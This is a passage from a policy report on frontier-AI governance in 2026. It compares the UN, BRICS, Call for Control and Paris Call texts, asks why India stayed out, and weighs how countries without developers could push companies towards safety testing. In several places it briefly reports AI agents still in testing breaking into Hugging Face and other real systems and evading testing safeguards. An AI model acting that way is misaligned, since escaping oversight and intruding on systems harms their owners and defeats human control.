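| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7 July | Nothing specific | Discussion of capacity, and a fund still to be set up |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation, Shanghai, July | Nothing reported | Help matching AI suppliers with buyers, alongside Chinese training and infrastructure |
| BRICS summit, New Delhi, September | No restraint | Wider access and digital skills, and a Chinese proposal on open-source models |
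| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation | Scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation in every region |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Disclosure, means of shutting models down, some independent evaluation | Evaluation methods and results that other regions can use more easily |

### The UN Global Dialogue in Geneva

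The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On the eve of the meeting, UN News asked whether AI could benefit everyone without causing "catastrophic harm", in a report carried by Global Issues as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). But the meeting's mandate was for governments to discuss cooperation, share good practice and help close digital divides, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, and did not include setting duties for developers.

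Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister speaking for India, said responsible governance had to preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse, and that India wanted an AI future that was "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive", according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He added that the New Delhi summit had reflected these principles. That was a generous description, since the New Delhi Declaration contains neither "safety" nor "rights". But his remarks suggest that Indian diplomats do not object to such words, which fits the view that the drafters left them out to suit Washington.

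Singh mainly argued that developing countries had to close their gaps in capacity before they could take a meaningful part in AI governance. He also wanted that governance to be handled at the UN, and warned against letting technology outrun diplomacy. In IANS's report of the speech, he asked nothing of frontier developers.

Uruguay also delivered a joint statement for the Group of 77 and China (2026), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, with more than 130 members. The statement is probably the closest thing to a common Global South position on AI, but it can't be independent of Beijing because China is part of the group. The South Centre warned that poorer countries could become dependent on foreign systems trained on their own national data, and said that a handful of large economies could not decide the rules alone. A government could share this objection to who decides and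 still support strict testing.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva produced a summary by its two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, instead of an agreement for governments to sign. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists digital divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, and the protection of children among the summary's recurring themes, but not restraint of frontier AI. The Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, called the risks "very real" but said governments should not "stop the innovation", according to Donmez (2026) in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*.

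Donmez also reported that Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said governments did not have to wait for all 193 member states to agree before acting, because countries from different regions could move first, as they had on climate change. She was talking mainly about protecting children, but Finland and Norway used the same method for frontier models eleven weeks later. Developing countries had made capacity their priority, but they left Geneva without any money for it. According to Donmez, Baerbock said that a proposed UN fund for AI would have to wait for the Assembly session that began in September, and that it was too early to discuss figures.

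The meeting did at least draw many governments. CADE counts delegations from 163 countries, and Tammsaar put the number at 170. Either figure is far higher than the number of countries that have endorsed any AI summit's text.

### The UN scientific panel

A week before the Dialogue, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in a preliminary report that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The panel has 40 members from every region. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates to serve in a personal capacity, according to the UN press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026). The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

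In September the panel addressed frontier risk more directly, publishing a brief on an incident involving AI agents and describing the possible loss of human control as a collective-security concern, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’*. Diplomats use "collective security" for threats that states should meet together, so the panel was in effect telling governments of countries without frontier developers that they shared the problem.

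The panel cannot compel anyone to act, but it is useful because a minister in Nairobi or Brasília can cite it without relying on an American company's account of its own models. The *International AI Safety Report* already serves a similar purpose, and Bengio leads both, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be. But the UN panel reports to a forum where every government has a seat, so developing countries may find it harder to dismiss its findings as somebody else's concern.

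### Shanghai and the BRICS summit

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China founded in the same month as the Geneva meeting, is meant to set standards, bring national approaches to AI governance closer together, and promote "supply-demand matching", according to an opinion article in The Indian Express. This matching presumably means introducing governments that need AI to companies that sell it, many of which would be Chinese.

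Beijing was making a wider offer to developing countries at the time, built around training and infrastructure. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the Shanghai conference that governance was "not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to seize the opportunities and take part in the global AI economy. This is almost exactly the development-first framing, expressed at a conference hosted by China rather than India.

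None of the organisation's reported functions includes testing for dangerous abilities or a duty to hold back a model. That could change. Standards might come to include safety tests, and an intergovernmental body can produce formal agreements, whereas the AI summits have produced only declarations. The Indian Express article makes the same point, but says China's leading role is likely to limit the organisation's reach outside the Global South.

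When India hosted the BRICS leaders in New Delhi in September, they called for access, safety, security and international cooperation, but not for restraint at the frontier. They also promised digital skills and a workforce ready for the future, and Mithun MK complained that they treated safety as one item in a list of desirable outcomes. Timing partly excuses the omission, since Amodei had only just published his essay and officials usually settle such declarations in advance. But the break-in at Hugging Face had happened two months earlier. If India had wanted to lead developing countries towards restraint, this meeting was the easiest place to start, because India set the agenda and China, which has frontier developers of its own, took part.

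Xi used the summit to propose BRICS cooperation on open-source AI and large language models. The offer is valuable to a government that had watched the United States cut off Anthropic's models in June, because nobody can switch off a model once the government has downloaded it. But the offer is hard to reconcile with a norm of restraint on catastrophic risk, because the developer can't take the model back either.

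### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the Call at the UN on 21 September. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries backed it on the first day, according to the Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The full text, in the Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and broken into real systems. The leaders then made three requests:

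- companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks;
- governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation";
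- UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The third request put thresholds back into an international text, apparently for the first time since the Seoul ministers' statement of 2024. In one respect it is weaker than the companies' own Seoul commitments, because crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, while companies that signed at Seoul promised not to go ahead. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report based on Politico's coverage, noted that the leaders did not ask anyone to stop or slow research. The request for "mandatory" tests is also weaker than it sounds, because only a government can make a test mandatory and the leaders addressed that request to companies.

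The Call is not binding. It creates no agency and does not specify which abilities would count as a threshold, according to Hindustan Times (2026). Its sponsors disagreed on where the institution should sit. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but wanted to leave other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN's name. Støre thought the G7 and the G20 were more focused.

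At launch the list did not include India, the United States, China, Britain, France or Japan, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The day after the launch, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI. A day later, Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to constrain the technology with new global governance structures. reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek account of Wall Street Journal reporting, covers both speeches.

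According to the same account, Støre and his allies, mostly Western leaders, assembled the Call by messaging one another, and Carney agreed within ten minutes of hearing from Støre. A text put together this way will reach some governments early, some late and some not at all. Britain, France and Japan were missing from the September list but signed the Paris Call seven weeks later. A government's absence from the first list is therefore poor evidence that it opposed the Call's aims.

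### The Paris Call

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron, the French president, held a remote meeting of governments and AI companies. It produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which is separate from the statement of the 2025 Paris summit. Nine states signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. BetaKit reported that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

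Unlike the Call for Control, this text's signatories include developers. They committed to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to have mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The last phrase covers the July incident, in which models that OpenAI was still testing caused the harm.

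The phrase "within their control" excludes copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The developers only acknowledged a risk from these copies, naming "abliteration", a technique that stops a downloaded model from refusing dangerous requests. The signatories named biological and chemical misuse and loss of control as dangers and praised the Seoul commitments, but they did not set thresholds or promise to withhold a model. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that Macron's office gave no timetable or sanctions.

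The offer on access is weaker than in September. Signatories said they wanted advanced AI to be "widely available to all". They recognised that existing networks of testing bodies could make evaluation methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. A ministry in a poor country could read these findings, but that would not enable it to run the tests itself.

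Two other passages may be more useful to a country like India. In one, governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when the harm crosses borders. In the other, the signatories committed to sharing information on serious incidents and early warnings. American companies disclosed intrusions to CERT-In that the affected Indian organisations had not noticed, so a reliable warning system would have helped those organisations more than another evaluation report.

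### How six countries responded

The table compares the two texts of autumn 2026 with the two earlier texts in which governments accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic or severe harm. The Seoul column follows the UK government's list, and the Bletchley column draws partly on Business Standard's *India agrees to historic international AI collaboration pact at UK summit*.

| Country | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Call for Control, list of 21 September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 | BRICS member |
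|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| South Africa | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The Call stayed open after its launch, and 28 countries had endorsed it by about 1 October. The Finnish president's list covers only the first day, so Brazil or Indonesia could have endorsed the Call later. The Indian Express article that gives the figure of 28 urges India to join, so India had not done so by then. The Paris Call is also open to new signatures.

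The six countries did not split along bloc lines. Five belong to BRICS, and two of those, South Africa and the UAE, backed the Call no more than nine days after a BRICS summit that had asked for no restraint. Kenya, the only one outside BRICS, also backed it. The South African and Emirati signatures also show that a government can accept development-first language at one meeting and frontier-risk language at the next without seeing a contradiction.

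India's other commitments suggest that it does not lead a separate camp. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight other governments, including the UAE, committing them to protect AI supply chains together. The signatories also agreed to set up working groups, including one on security and resilience, according to Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026). India could still have taken its own position on governance, but in autumn 2026 it did not propose one that others could join, either at BRICS or in response to the Call.

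The signatures fit better with a division between countries that mainly consume AI and those where the leading developers are based. The Wall Street Journal reported that the countries pressing hardest for global safeguards are mainly consumers. Finland, Norway, Kenya and South Africa would all have to live with other countries' models, but have little else in common. By this division, India belongs with the countries that signed, so its absence is more interesting than those of the United States and China.

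### Why India stayed out

The Indian government made two statements in the week of the Call's launch, but neither explains why India was missing from it. On the day of the launch, ministry officials refused to pause research, but the Call did not ask for a pause, and its first request was to companies of a kind India doesn't have. A day later the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told a meeting of Global South countries to use their existing platforms so that "our concerns do not get deprioritised", and offered to share AI tools developed in India. Outlook India's report does not mention him rejecting the Call.

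American pressure is an obvious possible explanation for India's decision not to sign. India had been asking both Anthropic and the US administration for access to Mythos since the spring, and the administration opposed any global control of AI. The United States had also endorsed both catastrophic-risk texts that India joined, Bletchley and Seoul. But the UAE, Australia and Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration and the Call while maintaining good relations with Washington. India may have felt it had more to lose than they did, or there may have been no American pressure.

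Another possible explanation is that India was not asked in time, which is plausible for September but much less so for November. Modi and Macron had met in Nice in June and set up a joint working group on AI governance, according to Deccan Herald's *Amid US curbs on Anthropic models, India, France call for inclusive AI* (2026). At that meeting, two days after the American order against Anthropic's models, Macron criticised a growing tendency to restrict access to AI models. It would be surprising if he had then left India out of his own initiative on frontier risk. Both governments had objected to restrictions on access, but by November only France had signed a text about risk.

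A third possibility is that Indian officials are reluctant to join texts they did not help to write. This would fit their statements about rules made elsewhere, and both texts started in Europe. However, India would lose very little by signing late, since the Call leaves its most important part, the proposed institution, for UN members to design. Singh had told the Geneva meeting that the UN was the right place for this. The Indian Express article goes further, arguing that India has a direct interest in safeguards because it uses frontier models widely without building them, and that its insistence on digital sovereignty gives it a claim to help write those safeguards.

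### Whether access clauses win signatures

Supporters of a wider coalition often assume that developing countries will sign a text on frontier risk if it also offers them something on access to AI. The Call for Control seems to support this. It sought oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and Kenya and South Africa signed.

The clause also matches what some of these governments want. Thigo, the Kenyan technology envoy, had asked in February for computing power and for training in testing models. Writing about Asia and the Pacific in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) called capacity-building the foundation of AI governance, because nobody can apply rules without trained regulators, auditors and testing tools. They also admitted that the region's policymakers, busy keeping up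 with foreign technology, had "barely moved the needle" on catastrophic risk. For governments in that position, a promise of evaluators would be a reason to think signing might have practical results.

The signatures are weak support for the idea. If Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa and the UAE count as developing countries but Singapore and Türkiye do not, then five of the Call's 20 original countries were developing, or 25%. The Paris Call, which had a weaker clause, had two of nine, or 22%. One more developing country in Paris would have raised its share to 30% and reversed the order.

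The comparison with Seoul counts more strongly against the hypothesis. By the same definition, ten developing countries signed the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, which also addressed both severe risks and sharing the benefits. Only Kenya and the UAE were on the Call's first list. Chile, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia were not, although the Call's access clause is at least as specific. Something other than access must have made the difference. Seoul was a summit with months of preparation and the United States signed its statement, while the Call had neither advantage.

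The individual cases can't settle it either:

- Kenya had already signed at Bletchley and Seoul, so it might well have signed a Call with no access clause at all.
- South Africa is the best case for the hypothesis, since it had joined neither earlier text. But the July break-ins, the launch during UN week and the personal approach by other leaders could each explain the change, and the Call does not record why any leader signed.
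- Bahrain signed both the Call and the Paris Call, which suggests that the strength of the clause made no difference to it.
- India, Brazil and Indonesia had the same clause in front of them in September and were not on the first list.

The clause may also offer the wrong kind of access. India asked Anthropic for a model, and its officials talk about chips and data. The Call offers the means to judge models, which is closer to what a safety institute needs than to what an economics ministry wants. The 22 leaders called on governments and regional organisations to ensure that every region had this capacity, but they promised nothing themselves and did not say who would pay. The clause would be a fairer test if it came with funding, perhaps through the UN fund that Baerbock mentioned, or if there were any sign that developing countries had asked for it during the drafting.

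The evidence is consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis. Access clauses did not deter any government from signing, and they give governments an answer to domestic critics who ask why they signed a text about other countries' models. The 90 countries that signed in New Delhi show that many governments will sign a text about access, but India did not test how much language about risk they would accept in one.

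### The meetings of 2027

At least three meetings in 2027 will give governments another chance. Switzerland, which was on neither the Call's first list nor the Paris Call's, will host the next AI summit in Geneva. The second Global Dialogue will be in New York, according to Donmez. Britain will hold the G20 presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants AI at the forefront of the discussions and has offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute, Libnanews reported.

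The G20 may be the most revealing of the three. India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, the United States and China are all members, and it normally adopts declarations by consensus. A government can stay off an open list of signatories without giving a reason, but in the G20 it would have to accept a British text on frontier risk, ask for changes or block it. The American government has strongly signalled that it would object to new global institutions. The Indian government would then have to decide whether to argue for the wording, let it be dropped, or agree to it only if an access clause of its own were added.

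## Can states without frontier developers change what developers do?

If the G20 adopts a British text on frontier risk in 2027, India, Brazil and South Africa could all endorse it, but none of them has a frontier developer at home to hold to it. Their endorsement would matter much more if they could change what companies in California or Hangzhou do. India had a good opportunity to try in February 2026, when the heads of several frontier developers came to New Delhi, but the promises it obtained required little of the companies. Developing countries also have some leverage through their customers, data-centre sites, laws and ability to test models. None of these is strong at present, and the first three depend heavily on the ability to test models.

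### The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments

Vaishnaw announced the commitments on 19 February, and thirteen companies signed. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven of them. Seven are foreign (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). All seven foreign companies had already signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, which now have 20 signatories by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's count.

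| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Test for severe risks, set thresholds, hold back a model that exceeds them | Publish aggregated data on how people use AI; test models in more languages and cultural contexts |
| Deadline | A safety framework before the next summit | Usage data by the next summit, in 2027 |
| Who does the work | Safety testers, and whoever approves a release | Data analysts and language specialists |
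| Can it stop a release? | Yes | No |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None |

A company a few weeks from launching a model might find that it can help a novice make a pathogen and that it gives poor advice about tuberculosis in Telugu. Under the Seoul commitments, the company should hold the model back until its safeguards against the pathogen risk are good enough. Under the New Delhi commitments, it should have tested the model in languages like Telugu, but it could launch despite the poor results. It could also pick an easier test, because companies choose their own tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

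The language testing could still do some good. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* that a health test translated from English might miss the questions Indians ask about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most of the West. They also cite a Microsoft Research survey that found only one benchmark for some languages with millions of speakers. They want local experts to help design the tests, independent evaluators to run them, and companies to publish the results. Otherwise, they warn, the promise could become a box-ticking exercise.

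The promise on usage data probably changed companies' behaviour less. Before the summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies of how people use their chatbots, and the other large companies hold similar usage records. A breakdown by country and occupation would help the Indian government, which has poor data on how AI affects jobs, but the companies promised only anonymised, aggregated findings.

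There seems to be no public record yet of what the thirteen companies have delivered, and the usage data is not due until the Geneva summit. The Asia Group says companies are to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary questionnaire for developers of advanced AI. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that a company needs three to four hours to complete it. None of the questionnaire's seven section titles mentions languages or usage. Brookings found that companies' answers are hard to compare and need stronger verification.

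Anthropic announced evaluations with three Indian organisations (Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI), and Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with community health workers on a set of tests called Samiksha. It's hard to credit the commitments with either project, since Anthropic announced its work at the summit and Samiksha existed by April.

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, was glad there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. In the same article, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that the official outcome left out loss of control. The summit doesn't show how much India could have obtained, because Indian officials do not seem to have asked for anything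 on thresholds.

### Customers

*India's AI Gambit*, a report from the Indian think tank NatStrat, argues that India can "legitimately demand responsible behaviour" from AI companies because it supplies many of their customers, along with talent and data. India has 1.4 billion people and is Anthropic's second-largest market. A government with a market that large could bar companies from selling models that had not passed independent tests.

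The strength of the threat depends on how much revenue a developer would lose. Developers rarely publish their income by country, and "second-largest market" could refer to users or to revenue. A $20 monthly subscription is expensive for most Indians, so many presumably use free versions, and a company loses little income when a free user leaves. The government is at a disadvantage in any negotiation because the companies know how much India is worth to them and it does not.

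A general ban would also hurt India quickly. Indian IT firms need good coding models to keep their foreign clients, so Infosys might suffer before Anthropic did. The government could more credibly threaten to block one dangerous model while leaving older ones on sale.

India could also use its own purchases to influence developers. In November, officials said the government might ask critical central and state departments to avoid foreign frontier models and agents completely, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models*. An official claimed that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of the leading ones, but didn't say how this was measured. A department with a usable Indian model could more easily threaten to stop buying a foreign one. But if it stops buying for good, the foreign company has nothing to gain by changing its conduct.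 Buying foreign models on the condition that India can test them would therefore give it more influence than a permanent ban.

### Data centres

Vaishnaw said at the summit that he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. The largest pledges run for much longer:

| Company | Pledge | Period or size |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries | $110 billion | Seven years |
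| Adani Group | $100 billion | By 2035 |
| Microsoft | $50 billion across the Global South, including $17.5 billion already committed to India | By 2030 |
| Google | $15 billion | A hub in Visakhapatnam |
| OpenAI, as a customer of Tata Consultancy Services | Amount not stated | 100 megawatts, which could grow to 1,000 |

If Reliance and Adani spread their pledged spending evenly over time, they would spend roughly $50 billion in the first two years. Singh and colleagues put India's total data-centre capacity at about 1,500 megawatts in 2025, before the summit, which was four times the 2020 level. They cite a projection of 9,000 megawatts by 2030. Reliance planned to have 120 megawatts of new capacity running by the end of 2026, so most of what the companies pledged in February probably remains unbuilt.

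The Indian government could have some leverage over developers because it can still set conditions on data centres that haven't been built yet. But so far Indian governments have competed to attract them. The 2026 budget gave a long tax holiday to cloud companies that use Indian infrastructure, and at least nine states have policies that commonly offer cheap land, subsidies or lower electricity tariffs. India has no national data-centre policy in force, and companies can build data centres without a full environmental impact assessment. Singh and colleagues worry that data centres will strain water and electricity supplies, but few of the state policies mention sustainability. Since these governments haven't made permits conditional on water use, they seem unlikely to use permits to require that AI models be tested for biological-weapons risks.

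The two largest pledges came from Indian conglomerates, which don't build frontier models, so a condition on Reliance would affect OpenAI only if it also covered Reliance's tenants.

### Legal duties

India's six-hour reporting rule misses intrusions that the victim never notices. A better rule would start the reporting period when a developer learns that its own model has reached an Indian system. This would place little burden on an honest company, but it would change the company's conduct by making it review its test records promptly. India could probably enforce the rule against a company with staff and offices in the country, such as Anthropic, which announced a Bengaluru office at the summit.

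The government can also require companies to run models on servers in India. This would address CERT-In's worry that using Mythos means sending sensitive data to an American company. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes a related arrangement, in which the Emirati company G42 and the American chip firm Cerebras are to build a supercomputer in India. It will be built with Emirati money but will have to follow Indian rules, including a requirement to store data in the country.

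Local hosting gives a government more control over its data but no say in how a developer tests its models or sets its thresholds. It could also make catastrophic risk slightly worse, because each new site that holds a copy of a model is another place it could be stolen from. A careful developer might therefore reasonably refuse to put its most dangerous model in a local data center.

The proposed Indian law could reach further. Officials told NDTV that, besides vetting models before release, they might consider whether developers should limit some of a model's functions or restrict who can use it. However, according to The Asia Group, India and the United States announced an "AI Opportunity Partnership" on the sidelines of the February summit, in which both pledged regulation that favours growth over restriction. An American official could cite that pledge against an Indian testing rule,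 although the American government itself ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users four months after the summit.

### Testing capacity

A government that can't test a model, or judge someone else's test, has to take the developer's word for whether it has met these conditions. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), which announced India's AI Safety Institute, describes a "hub and spoke" structure in which universities, research institutes and companies join a central hub and take on projects. *New India Samachar* (March 2026), a government magazine, described the institute as connecting these groups and developing tools and frameworks. The institute sounds more like a research programme than a laboratory with its own testers.

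The October article in Hindustan Times said that no Indian body existed solely to test models before they reach Indian users, so the institute has probably tested no frontier models for dangerous abilities. The article also said that the armed forces need a tester too, because they are considering AI for everything from payroll to targeting and should not rely only on the seller's assurances.

The government doesn't seem to have published a separate budget for the institute. It belongs to the IndiaAI Mission's "safe and trusted" part, which has a little over $2 million for all its work. Britain initially gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its own institute.

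An opinion article in ThePrint calls India a "conspicuous and costly outlier" because its government lacks technical judgement of its own. Gupta's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reports that officials checked Indian systems with other models instead of waiting for Mythos, so the criticism seems slightly unfair to them. On 3 July Krishnan said that existing models could handle 60 to 70% of the testing exercise, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). A later report made the much stronger claim that those models had 60 to 70% of Mythos's abilities.

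These officials were using models to test software, whereas an AI safety institute tests the models themselves, but the skills overlap for cyberattacks. Someone who has watched several models search government login systems for flaws is well placed to judge how dangerous a new model is. It would be sensible to recruit the institute's first testers from CERT-In's team. Tests for biological risk would need different people.

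Kenya instead became a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, with eight other countries and the EU. The members have tested models together, including in Kiswahili, where Kenya can contribute usefully. Kenya can also see how better-equipped institutes work and take part when members compare methods. But the network can't order a company to do anything, and membership doesn't give Kenya the early access to unreleased models that companies have granted to Britain.

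Countries could also share a laboratory. Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland use the 2027 summit to discuss a CERN-like institution that could audit models independently for countries that can't afford to. They see little interest among the leading AI countries in a global watchdog, but a laboratory that only published results would threaten those countries less.

### A data-centre permit that requires testing

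Suppose an American developer wants to build a 1,000-megawatt data centre in a country with no frontier developer. Singh and colleagues give an Indian construction cost of about $7 a watt, and at that rate the data centre would cost about $7 billion. The government grants the permit on the condition that, before the developer runs a new frontier model there, an evaluator the developer doesn't control tests the model's ability to help with weapons, hack into systems and evade human control. If the model exceeds an agreed threshold, the developer can't run it there until it has adequate safeguards.

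Suppose also that each round of tests costs $5 million and the developer releases four such models a year. Testing would then cost $20 million a year, or about 0.3% of the cost of construction. The developer would probably mind the delay and the loss of secrecy much more than the money. It could respond in several ways:

- It could comply, especially if the government accepted tests that the British institute or another member of the network had already done.
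- It could comply on paper, by finding a friendly evaluator or lobbying for a threshold that its models would never reach.
- It could run only older models in the new data centre and serve its newest one from abroad.
- It could rent space from a local company, so that the permit holder had no control over the models.
- It could build somewhere else, perhaps in a neighbouring state or country that asked for no tests.
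- It could ask the American government to object.

The government could prevent some of this by choosing the evaluator itself and applying the condition to tenants. It could also apply the condition to every model sold in the country, wherever the model runs, but its leverage would then come from access to Indian customers rather than from the building. The national government could stop companies from playing one Indian state against another by making the tax holiday conditional on testing.

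A government has the least bargaining power before construction, when the developer can easily leave. Its position is stronger once the developer has invested $7 billion, so the developer will want a contract that rules out new conditions. The government therefore needs to include testing in the original contract. Countries competing for the same projects would do better if they agreed on one set of conditions, which they could do without a seat in the small core group that the two-track proposal would create.

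Even a well-drafted permit would not have covered the July break-ins, because OpenAI's models were still in internal testing. A government could ask the developer to follow safety rules for all its models everywhere, including during training. But hosting a single data centre is unlikely to give it that much influence over a company that can build elsewhere.

### Dependence on foreign models and chips

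The strongest reason to doubt that these countries can bargain at all is that they need the developers more than the developers need them. The Indian government accepts much of this argument. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of its January 2026 economic survey, describes frontier AI as concentrated in a few firms with the money, computing power and political connections to build it.

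Many governments have tried to reduce their dependence through "sovereign AI" projects, publicly backed efforts to build computing power, models or datasets at home. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Washington think tank CNAS, tracks 184 of them. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a country that builds its own data centres to escape American cloud companies only moves its dependence to another part of the supply chain.

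The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April. This might reflect growing independence, but a government may have a foreign supplier it hasn't named.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 11 of the projects in India, more than in any other country, but finds that every sovereign model that a government or its partners have trained from scratch lags far behind the frontier. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 27 times as many as Sarvam AI's largest current model. If an American developer withdrew rather than accept an Indian testing rule, Indian companies would have no home-grown model of similar ability to switch to. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, told the summit that every organisation running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off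 button". He has an interest in saying this because he sells an alternative to American models, but the American order of June supported his point.

Dependence gives these countries a little influence. CNAS advises the American government to make access more predictable, because fear of being cut off is driving other countries to build systems that avoid American technology. Chinese models were largely absent from sovereign AI projects before 2025 and now appear in projects in six countries, including Egypt, Uganda and Kazakhstan. A government that can credibly turn to China may get better prices or firmer guarantees from American companies.

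Playing suppliers against each other improves a government's access but is less likely to get it better safety testing. Threatening to use a downloadable Chinese model puts little pressure on an American developer to accept independent tests, because the Chinese model might have had none and nobody could recall it. The tactic probably weakens the catastrophic-risk norm unless the government applies the same testing rule to both suppliers.

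Joshi is more hopeful. She thinks full sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they can still manage their dependence and keep some autonomy. Singh and colleagues suggest that India make itself hard to replace in part of the hardware supply chain, such as the packaging and testing of processors. They also warn that India's bargaining position may weaken as frontier AI grows. Either strategy would take years and would first have to succeed commercially.

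Countries have previously influenced a product they don't make. In March 2019, after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, Ethiopia, Singapore, Australia and India grounded the plane or barred it from their airspace before the American regulator acted. None of them builds large airliners, but along with China and the European Union they made it very hard for the United States to keep the plane flying.

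The countries that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX had advantages that they lack with AI. Each had an aviation authority that airlines already obeyed, and airlines could fly other planes. A grounded plane also can't hurt anyone, whereas a model that India refuses to license could still break into an Indian bank from abroad. Even with these advantages, the countries acted only after two crashes had killed 346 people.
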